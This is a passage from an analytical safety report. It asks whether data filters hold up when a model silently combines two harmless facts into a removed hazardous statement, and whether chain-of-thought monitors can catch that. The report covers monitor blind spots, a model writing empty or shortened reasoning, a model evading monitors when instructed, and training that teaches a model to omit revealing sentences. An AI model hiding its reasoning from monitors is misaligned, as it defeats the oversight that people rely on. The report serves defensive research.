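To separate the two, a researcher would test one pretrained model before and after reinforcement learning, both times without written reasoning, on questions that can't be answered by shortcuts. The researcher would also need to test each fact separately, because better recall could raise the score. None of the comparisons above does this. Until a developer has such a result for its own models, it can't assume that reasoning training leaves latent composition unchanged.

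### What OpenAI has said about Astra

A change of architecture could matter more than scale or reasoning training, because looping, which means running the same layers again, removed much of the failure in small models. The Information reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reported in Fortune that only part of the network is looped. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

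Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a public response, reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't describe the design there, and Kahn reports that he promised more details later.

OpenAI has confirmed a limit on depth, but the account of how it built the network comes from press reports. Raschka writes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that The Information may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. Sheffield and colleagues say only that Astra may be using a looped transformer.

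Depth here means the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Sheffield and colleagues define a version that counts only operations between points where the model produces text that people can read, which makes it a measure of opaque serial depth. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each hidden state contains, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per hidden state and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the size of the hidden state adds less than 5%. Running all 80 layers twice doubles the depth to 13,760.

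A factor of two in depth isn't trivial. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of models with open weights has grown slowly in recent years, because developers have mostly let models write more instead of making the networks deeper. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. This is inferred from public information, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

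Pachocki's statement responds to a worry about how much a model can compute out of sight. It doesn't settle whether the model can combine stored facts, because networks of equal depth can differ greatly in this ability. For example, the looped models of Kohli and colleagues succeeded where an ordinary network with the same amount of computation failed. Whether people can still follow what Astra writes is a separate question, on which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports some failures in adversarial tests.

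How much looping helps would depend heavily on which layers OpenAI loops and how many times. If it loops only a block of layers and the fact that P needs C sits outside that block, a second pass might not help the model find it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four passes, based on Pachocki's statement. Its survey of published looped models, compiled by an AI model, lists Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, at an average of 32 passes in training, Ouro at four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, at two. If that pattern holds, large models may keep using few passes because each one takes more compute.

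The number of passes might also not be fixed. The same post reports Greenblatt's point that Pachocki's statement would be true of a model whose depth OpenAI currently keeps low but could easily increase. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. But Kohli and colleagues found that extra passes at test time let small looped models follow longer chains than they had trained on. A developer with such a model could therefore change its ability to combine facts without changing its weights or training text.

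The reports and Pachocki's statement don't show how well Astra performs latent composition. Measuring that would require a test like Greenblatt's, in which Astra answers immediately and runs the same number of passes as it does for users.

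## Can monitoring of written reasoning serve as a backstop?

A model that reasons in writing can already work out the statement that the filter removed. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well on new combinations of facts once they could write out the steps, and developers now train many of their models to reason at length before answering. The developer of such a model needs a monitor, a second system that reads the chain of thought and can stop the answer. A monitor has a good chance of catching a long derivation, but it is much less reliable when the derivation combines only two facts, because a capable model may not need to write any of it down.

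### What the monitor would read

Suppose a user asks which catalyst compound K needs, and the model writes in its chain of thought, "K is made by process P. P needs catalyst C. So K needs C." The last sentence is the statement the filter removed, and a monitor that can recognise it can stop the answer there. But the model might write only the two premises, "K is made by P, and P needs C", and then answer "C", in which case the removed statement doesn't appear in the chain of thought.

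The developer left the premises in the training text because they looked harmless, and they look harmless in a chain of thought too. "P needs C" comes up whenever someone asks about another product of P. If the monitor flags every mention of it, the developer blocks answers about all 40 of P's harmless products in the earlier example. If the monitor flags "K is made by P", the developer blocks answers for people reading about the history of the chemical industry. The monitor therefore has to recognise the two facts as a pair.

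To recognize dangerous reasoning, a monitor needs some version of the knowledge that the filter removed, such as a list of hazardous statements. Without a list, it would have to infer that K, P and C are dangerous in combination. The filter relies on the main model failing to make a similar inference, so a copy of the filtered model would be a poor monitor.

Researchers have mostly tested whether monitors can catch a model misbehaving. Models often write openly about misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from real reasoning texts. A model that combines two facts about catalysts to answer a question isn't misbehaving, and its reasoning needn't contain anything so conspicuous.

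### Why long reasoning has to be written

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why a chain of thought can show what a model is doing. On some tasks, the model can't succeed without writing out its reasoning. On others, it could manage without doing so but tends to write it out anyway. A monitor can use this tendency, but a change in training could remove it.

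According to the argument for necessity, if a task needs a long enough series of steps, each using the result of the one before, a transformer has to write some of those results as text. While the model computes its next token, each layer can use results only from the layers below it. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token as input, so the text serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect that people can understand this text, because models learn in pretraining to use words much as people do. They warn that heavy reinforcement learning could weaken this habit.

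Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify "long enough" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which transforms one number or combines two, for instance by adding them. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path, so operations that can run at the same time don't add to each other's depth. Adding n numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

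Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then replace any negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input per unit) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs per unit) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
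| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The longest path through this network has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations.

Different circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

The size of C can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a huge table of precomputed answers would count as a circuit, and for some very deep designs it could be shallower than the computation it replaced. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one suitable circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

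Opaque serial depth counts only the operations a model can chain together between two points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the operations behind a single token. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, the bound on this depth is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,322 + 20 · 17 = 11,662. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can chain together up to about 1,000 times as many operations, but people can read those tokens.

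These figures are useful mainly for comparing models measured by the same method. Sheffield and colleagues, whose depth formula appeared in the previous section, count more computation as a single operation, so they get a lower figure for the same model. For Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, they get 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490.

### Two look-ups fit inside one pass

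A limit of about 11,000 operations in a row may rule out a lot of hidden planning, but a model can still combine two facts within it. Zhang and colleagues studied two-hop questions in transformers with eight layers. In the 80-layer model from the previous section, eight layers account for 688 of the total depth of 6,880. A large model probably needs more than eight layers to find two real facts among everything it knows, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without writing any reasoning, so one pass through a current model can be enough.

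The necessity argument therefore gives a developer reason to expect a model to write down a long derivation, but no reason to expect it to write down a derivation from two facts. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will need written reasoning as models do more of it internally. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers also need ways to find out which dangerous capabilities a model has without its chain of thought. Latent composition of hazardous facts would be one such capability.

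*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) gives some idea of where short reasoning ends and long reasoning begins. Models tracked four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and then gave the final arrangement. Guessing one of the 24 possible arrangements would succeed about 4% of the time. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on two swaps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained model (0.6 billion parameters) to 58% for the largest (14 billion). With four or more swaps, every capable model was at chance. When the 14-billion-parameter model could write the steps, it was almost always right, even with 24 swaps.

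Greenblatt's results for frontier models are similar, with some success on two and three hops and chance-level performance on four. The tasks are very different, since Xin's prompts contained everything the model needed, whereas Greenblatt's models had to recall each fact. But both sets of results suggest that today's models can do two steps without writing out their reasoning and need to write it out at around four. Monitoring would therefore help more when a filter leaves only long chains of facts leading to the removed statement than when two remaining facts are enough to derive it.

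Xin mainly wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on the steps in its chain of thought, so Xin gave each model the start of a solution containing one wrong arrangement and checked whether it continued from that arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 models did so 16–18% of the time, and the largest did so 97–100% of the time. Most of this trend comes from ability, because a model that can't track the letters can't carry an error forward. But when Xin counted only the problems that a model had tracked correctly by itself, reliance on the written steps still rose with size among the capable models. Post-training made almost no difference in models with 4 billion parameters or more.

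These results are encouraging for long derivations because they suggest that a larger model uses the steps it writes, but they don't carry over to derivations from two facts. Xin cites Lanham and colleagues, who earlier found that on many tasks larger models depended less on their chains of thought. The two findings are compatible if models rely on written reasoning only where they need it. As models get better at answering two-hop questions directly, their answers may depend less on the steps they write. Xin's largest model is also far smaller than frontier models.

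### How fast depth is growing

Depth limits how many facts a model could combine without writing out its reasoning, so its growth matters to a developer whose filter leaves only long routes. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). Under a standard rule for spending computation efficiently, active parameters grow with the square root of training computation, so depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would grow about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000.

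A design change could increase depth much faster. Running the whole network twice for each token doubles the depth, which is equivalent to several years of ordinary growth. Some experimental models feed a hidden state back into the first layer instead of a token, so nothing readable appears between steps. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand. Sheffield and colleagues also count designs in which models store memories as hidden states or exchange hidden states directly with each other.

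Google's DiffusionGemma shows how hard it can be to judge such a design. It drafts a whole block of text at once and revises the draft in up to 48 steps, passing lists of numbers from step to step along with the words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 on its depth, 28.6 times the figure for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. They found they could cut the lists of numbers down to the information in a few likely tokens at each position without hurting benchmark scores. If those tokens count as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. In their tests, monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

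Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a model of high depth. They doubt that methods for interpreting internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these methods to work less well on larger models. A developer who reports a low depth should therefore also report which parts of the computation it counted as readable. Combining two facts already fits in a single pass, so this choice doesn't matter there, but it could affect whether four or five facts are still too many to combine without readable steps.

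### What monitors can tell about current models

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published a set of evaluations of monitorability that OpenAI now uses for its models. A model carries out a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers check that answer against the truth. In intervention tests, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the model's answer. In process tests, the problems have only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

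Process tests are the most relevant to a filter, because the monitor would have to detect that the model reached C from K by way of P. But the published results don't cover models that combine harmless facts into a hazardous one, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a monitor would catch this.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, g-mean², as the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 90% of true cases and passes 95% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

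A monitor with a score like that can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model derives a removed statement in one conversation out of 10,000. In a million conversations, the monitor in this example would catch 90 of the 100 derivations but also flag 49,995 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be genuine. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the model can easily try again. Retrying probably wouldn't help here, because a second answer to a harmless question about catalysts would contain the same facts and set off the same alarm.

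OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. Averaged over the evaluations, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty chains of thought than Sol did.

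Part of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, but on some tests it remained. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) from coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains). A model could clearly explain its answer about compound K without mentioning P.

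When OpenAI tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models could under the same condition, including tasks that call for an immediate number. According to OpenAI, evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that, without a chain of thought, Astra may be able to do tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could, measured by how long the tasks take people. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Subramani that Astra performs strongly on multi-hop reasoning, but gives no figures.

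If latent composition is among the abilities that improved, that improvement both ends the filter's protection and removes the text the monitor would have read, because a model that can get from K to C silently no longer needs to write P. A developer who treats the filter and the monitor as independent and multiplies their failure rates will overestimate the protection they give. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, although it found no evidence that the model can hide reasoning that a task requires.

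OpenAI reports the decrease without fully explaining it. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth, perhaps through looping, could have contributed. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested this possibility on two small looped models from the Ouro family. In one stress test, designed to make monitoring harder, running the smaller model for eight passes instead of the usual four lowered its monitorability on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores on science and engineering questions also fell, but scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The looped models were generally no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. So looping might explain some of Astra's decline, but a developer can't infer poor monitorability from a looped design alone.

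There is less evidence about other companies' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* applies the same evaluations and finds that Beam matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests. That comparison doesn't show whether either model is easier or harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Korbak and colleagues warn that training directly on the chain of thought can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. If a developer finds "K needs C" in a chain of thought and trains the model not to write it, the model might learn to leave out the sentence and still give the answer. The developer would then lose a warning sign without removing the model's ability to combine the two facts.

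### Where nobody reads the reasoning

The developer of an open-weight model can't count on a monitor to read the model's written reasoning. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use one, and someone who wants the hazardous answer has no reason to.

When someone asks the right question, an open-weight model that reasons well in writing and knows the premises can derive a statement that an explicit-statement filter removed. Its failure at latent composition gives no protection, because it doesn't have to answer immediately. The filter could still help if the model doesn't know one of the premises or the user doesn't know what to ask. Otherwise, the developer needs a filter that also removes premises.

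A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor every chain of thought the model writes. If users can turn reasoning off, there is nothing to monitor, and the filter again depends on the model failing at latent composition. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but that solves only part of the problem, because Astra sometimes writes an empty chain of thought even with reasoning on.

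A developer may monitor a model's chain of thought without checking for recombined facts. OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour, for example, covers all use of Astra with tools, such as running code. But answering a question about a catalyst needs no tools, and a correct answer isn't misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's other safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, may still check the question.

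### Checking the answer instead

A developer can also monitor the question and the final answer. If the question names K and the answer names C, a monitor with the right list can recognise the removed statement. This works equally well whether the model combined the premises silently, wrote them out, or found the statement in its prompt, so it doesn't depend on the chain of thought being accurate, complete or even present.

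When the danger lies in the information itself, the answer has to contain it to be useful to the person asking, so a monitor may not need to read the reasoning. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that read only a model's actions and final outputs did substantially worse than monitors that also read the reasoning. But those evaluations often test how or why a model did something, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, and the final text may not reveal that. OpenAI also expects a monitor to recognise highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, but not subtler problems such as deliberate underperformance. Astra was easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from its actions and outputs alone, although OpenAI attributes part of that difference to flaws in the tests.

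False alarms should also be easier to control, because "P needs C" belongs in many harmless answers, while K and C together are much more specific. The developer still has to refuse people with good reasons to ask about K, but it no longer has to block every question about P.

The developer could monitor answers with the same classifier that found the hazardous statements in the training text, and could add newly discovered hazards to the monitor after release without pretraining the model again. But this monitor would miss the same phrasings that the filter missed. If the classifier misses 5% of the ways to phrase a statement, using a second, independent classifier with the same error rate as the monitor would reduce the share missed by both to 0.25%. The model may have learned the removed statement from the phrasings the filter missed, and may repeat them in its answers. A separately built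 monitor would therefore be safer, and one that also reads the reasoning might catch some answers it would otherwise miss. None of this helps once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave out the answer monitor too.

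## How much improvement should the margin allow for?

A developer who relies on a model's failure to combine facts needs a margin between the ability measured in a test and the level at which the filter stops protecting people. On fairly moderate assumptions, if the developer plans to reuse the filter for 18 months, the model's odds of combining the facts successfully should start at about a thirtieth of the odds at which the filter stops working. Even that margin wouldn't be enough if a new network design removed this weakness in a single release.

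### What can change after the test

Most obviously, the developer may train a stronger model with the same filter, as OpenAI did when it reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. But a finished model can also get better at combining facts. Users can train it further through a fine-tuning service, or on their own machines if they have the weights. Zhang and colleagues needed less than an hour of extra training to repair much of the failure in their small transformer. Someone may also find a better prompt after release. Greenblatt's filler numbers, for instance, nearly doubled Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions.

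Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a margin for some of this improvement, in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing and gave it a dangerous capability. Anthropic added that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw it, so the margin only has to last until the next test, plus the time needed to respond to a bad result. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one if it couldn't put adequate interim safeguards in place.

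A developer who has released a model's weights can still test it, but can't act on the result. The margin has to cover whatever anyone learns to do with those weights for as long as people use them. The weights don't improve by themselves, so the developer shouldn't base this margin on how fast frontier models are improving. Before release, the developer should fine-tune and prompt the model as hard as a determined user would, and leave room for methods nobody has invented yet.

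### Many routes and long tasks

A test usually measures how often a model makes one inference. The danger may depend on many inferences, so it can be much larger or smaller than the test score suggests. The calculations that follow are illustrations based on assumed inputs.

Suppose 50 routes lead to a removed statement, and the model succeeds on each route 2% of the time. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so success on one says nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

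1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A developer who tested a single route would measure a 2% success rate and think the filter was almost perfect. To keep the overall chance below 20% with fifty routes, each route would have to succeed less than 0.45% of the time. Fifty routes is a lot but not absurd, since Wang and colleagues found about 30 per fact for the best-connected facts about Harry Potter characters.

The 64% assumes that the 50 routes succeed or fail independently. If they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they share a bridge entity, the chance is only 2%. If they succeed or fail together only within ten independent groups of five, it is 18%. If no two routes ever succeed together, it is 100%. A 2% success rate per route is compatible with all of these. Yang and colleagues found that success varied greatly with the type of bridge entity, so routes with the same type of bridge entity probably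 tend to succeed or fail together, which would make 64% too high. A developer can check by asking the model about several routes to each conclusion and counting the conclusions it reaches by at least one of them.

Other hazards need several inferences to succeed. If a task needs three, and the model makes each one 20% of the time, it completes the task

0.2³ = 0.8%

of the time. Here, dependence makes things worse. If the three inferences succeed or fail together, the model completes the task 20% of the time. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the danger when one success among many is enough, and to understate it when every step has to work.

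The 0.8% also applies only if the user gets one attempt. A user who can check each answer before moving on could try again. With five independent attempts at each step, the user has a 67% chance of getting through a given step and a 30% chance of completing the task.

Low scores on long tasks can also rise quickly. If the success rate for each inference triples from 20% to 60%, about what Gemini 3 Pro scored on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, the success rate for a task that needs three inferences rises 27-fold, from 0.8% to 21.6%.

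### How long a filter lasts at a steady rate of improvement

A steady trend is easier to project in odds than in percentages, because a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 2%, they are 1 to 49, and at 20%, they are 1 to 4. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(49 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.6 doublings

If the odds of a correct answer double every 6 months, accuracy goes from 2% to 20% in about 22 months. If they double every 4 months, it takes about 14 months. Suppose the filter fails once accuracy reaches 20%, and the developer keeps the filtering recipe for 18 months. With a 6-month doubling time, accuracy is 14% by then and the filter still holds. With a 4-month doubling time, accuracy is 32%, and the filter failed a few months earlier.

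Neither doubling time measures latent composition. Greenblatt's scores for GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro would imply a doubling every eight or nine months, but two models from different companies are a poor basis for a trend.

The 20% threshold is an assumption too. This table shows how many months it takes to get from 2% to other levels at which the filter might fail:

| Accuracy at which the filter fails | Odds double every 6 months | Odds double every 4 months |
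|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 5 |
| 10% | 15 | 10 |
| 20% | 22 | 14 |
| 50% | 34 | 22 |

A recipe kept for 18 months fails in both cases with a threshold of 10% and holds in both with a threshold of 50%, so the developer has to justify the threshold as carefully as the growth rate. If users can easily check an answer, even 5% may be too high, because 20 independent attempts would produce one correct answer on average. A higher threshold is easier to defend if users can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and would lose months to a mistake. The number of routes also matters. If the filter counts as failing when there is a 20% chance that any route succeeds, then with 50 independent routes it fails before the model improves at all.

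None of this includes gains from prompting or further training. Greenblatt's filler numbers slightly more than doubled Opus 4's odds of answering correctly. Suppose better prompts double the odds once and further training doubles them again. If the odds also double every 6 months for 18 months, the total is five doublings, or a factor of 32. To stay below 20%, accuracy must then start below about 0.8%. If the odds double every 4 months instead, it must start below about 0.3%, and confirming a rate that low requires a large test.

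Allowing one doubling of the odds for prompting may be too little. On one of Gao's questions, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 20% to 80%, which is four doublings of the odds.

### When the trend is no guide

These projections assume that the next model will be a somewhat better version of the last one. A switch to a looped transformer breaks that assumption. Kohli and colleagues tested ordinary networks whose scores showed no sign that looped ones would succeed.

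A model can also improve abruptly without a change in design, as one of Yao and colleagues' models did when they doubled the number of training questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. Scores at chance are especially hard to extrapolate from, because a model can score at chance whether or not the next one will do far better.

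In these cases, the developer should decide when to retest by watching for changes that could end the failure, not by the calendar. Going by the experiments so far, a developer should stop relying on the filter until it has retested if any of these things happens:

- The new model reuses layers, feeds hidden states back into the network, or runs more passes than the tested model did.
- The training text contains many more sentences that combine facts, for instance because reasoning models wrote some of it.
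- Post-training teaches the model to do steps of its chain of thought silently.
- The model becomes almost perfect at combining facts it has practised combining. In Kohli and colleagues' looped models, this came shortly before success with unpractised facts.
- Someone publishes a prompting or fine-tuning method that markedly improves direct answers to two-hop questions.

The first three are the developer's own decisions, so it knows about them before training and can retest early. It could train a small model with the new design on invented facts before it pretrains the large one. If the small model combines the facts, the developer can still widen the filter without having to pretrain the large model twice. If the small model doesn't combine them, the developer learns less, since Zhang and Chen found that such results can change with details of the set-up.

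Anthropic has adopted a similar rule. It assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A looped design would presumably count as such an advance, but the rule would help a filter only if the assessment tested latent composition.

It is still useful for a developer to set a maximum time between tests, because small improvements in prompting can add up without any one of them being large enough to trigger a new test.

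### Margins in the developers' frameworks

Large developers publish policies for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI safety non-profit METR, compares twelve of them. Most define dangerous levels of capability, which developers compare with their test results. In Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, these levels describe broad abilities, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a weapon. A developer who relies on a filter would have to set a separate margin for latent composition, but the policies show how companies have approached the same problem elsewhere.

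The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because specific methods could become outdated and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

The 2025 version still had fixed rules for when to test again. Anthropic would retest when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested, meaning that the new model performed as well as if the company had trained the older one with four times the computation. It would also retest after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. The limit had once been three months, but Anthropic found that this left too little time to test thoroughly and improve its methods. The company also had to forecast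 informally how much scores would improve before the next round of tests. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

The July 2026 version does not include the fixed rules or the required forecasts. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it publishes this analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

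A developer that retests only when a model is "significantly more capable" overall could miss an improvement in combining facts, which is what matters for the filter. Fu and colleagues' DiscoLoop design, for example, barely beat plain looping on general benchmarks but did far better at combining invented facts.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to act when a margin runs out. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, it has committed to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

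A company can build a margin into a threshold without choosing a number. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Likewise, a developer that expects the next model to defeat a filter could replace the filter, even if the present model still fails the test.

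Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to describing a margin explicitly. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical capability level, leaving a safety buffer so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach the critical level between two assessments. The company may move the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. It also tries to test models with the extra software and computation that users are likely to add, which partly addresses the problem of better prompting.

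The framework doesn't specify the buffer's size. If a model triggers an alert but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but a developer under commercial pressure could use up its margin this way. Google DeepMind also relies partly on size and general benchmarks to decide whether a later version of a model needs the full assessment again, so it could miss an improvement like DiscoLoop's.

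Developers' rules give open-weight models little special treatment. Google DeepMind can accept a lower level of security for a model if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks, but its rule doesn't then require a larger buffer. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse if the weights were public, because fine-tuning can probably remove safeguards easily.

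In May 2026, OpenAI said that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, was still the foundation of its approach. By August, it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused some work on the model without waiting for proof.

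For a filter, this standard would require the developer to show that the model can't combine the facts. Without such a standard, the developer could keep using the filter until someone showed that the model can combine them.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These are better times to review a filter than fixed dates, because each comes before more people get access to the model. But the first review comes after pretraining, when widening the filter is expensive.

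### Arguing from inability

OpenAI's new process also includes safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case built on an "inability argument", citing Clymer and colleagues (2024) and work by Goemans and colleagues. The argument is that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch breaks this claim into specific dangerous capabilities and calls for evidence that the system lacks each one. The sketch is illustrative, and the paper doesn't claim such a case would be sound or sufficient.

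Goemans and colleagues worked out a fuller version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer describes how someone could use the model to do harm, derives test tasks from those descriptions, decides under what conditions to run them, and connects the results to the main claim. For compound K, the developer might start with a person who asks which catalyst K needs. The test tasks would be questions about harmless compounds whose premises are about as common in the training text as K's. The conditions would include the best known prompts and some fine-tuning. To support the main claim, the developer would have to explain why success on the harmless questions predicts success on the hazardous one, and why the margin is large enough.

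An inability argument gets weaker as models improve. In its 2026 recommendations on misaligned models, Anthropic accepts that an early case may rely heavily on what models can't do, but expects later cases to need other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions. For most capabilities, a developer can add safeguards when the model gains the capability. But an explicit-statement filter works only while the model can't combine the facts it knows, so the developer needs a replacement ready before the model learns to do so.

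*Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. The developer of a closed model can do the same. With open weights, users choose the setting the model runs in and when to stop using it, so the case has to hold on the day of release for settings the developer has never seen.

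## What would a test before release show?

A careful test can show how often a finished model combines facts of the kinds the testers chose, under the prompts and extra training they tried. No laboratory or institute appears to have published such a test for a model pretrained on filtered text. Separate experiments contain the parts of such a test, and a developer could put them together.

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared filtered models with unfiltered ones, but tested whether the models knew a subject, not whether the models could derive a removed statement. Wang and colleagues came closer by asking a model, after it had unlearned a fact, about the premises on each route to that fact. They rated each route by the premise the model was least sure of. This shows whether the fact still follows from what the model knows, but a model can know every premise and still fail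 to combine them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* has a similar limit, because a separate language model judges whether the forgotten fact follows from the remaining ones.

Unlearned models are also a poor substitute for filtered ones, because unlearning tends to damage the premises from which a model could infer the target facts. Wang and colleagues tried one method that trained Qwen3.5-27B to forget only the target facts, but it still scored 0.799 out of 1 for breaking the routes to them. A filter that removes only explicit statements of the target facts leaves those routes intact.

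### Choosing harmless stand-ins

The testers need harmless statements that resemble the removed ones. Each should follow from two premises in the training text but never appear there itself. For compound K, a stand-in might be the catalyst needed to make an ordinary dye, where the process that makes the dye is in one document and the catalyst for that process is in another.

A developer can find stand-ins by searching the training text for pairs of premises whose conclusion no document states. The developer can also pick harmless conclusions and filter them out along with the hazardous ones, but has to plan this before pretraining.

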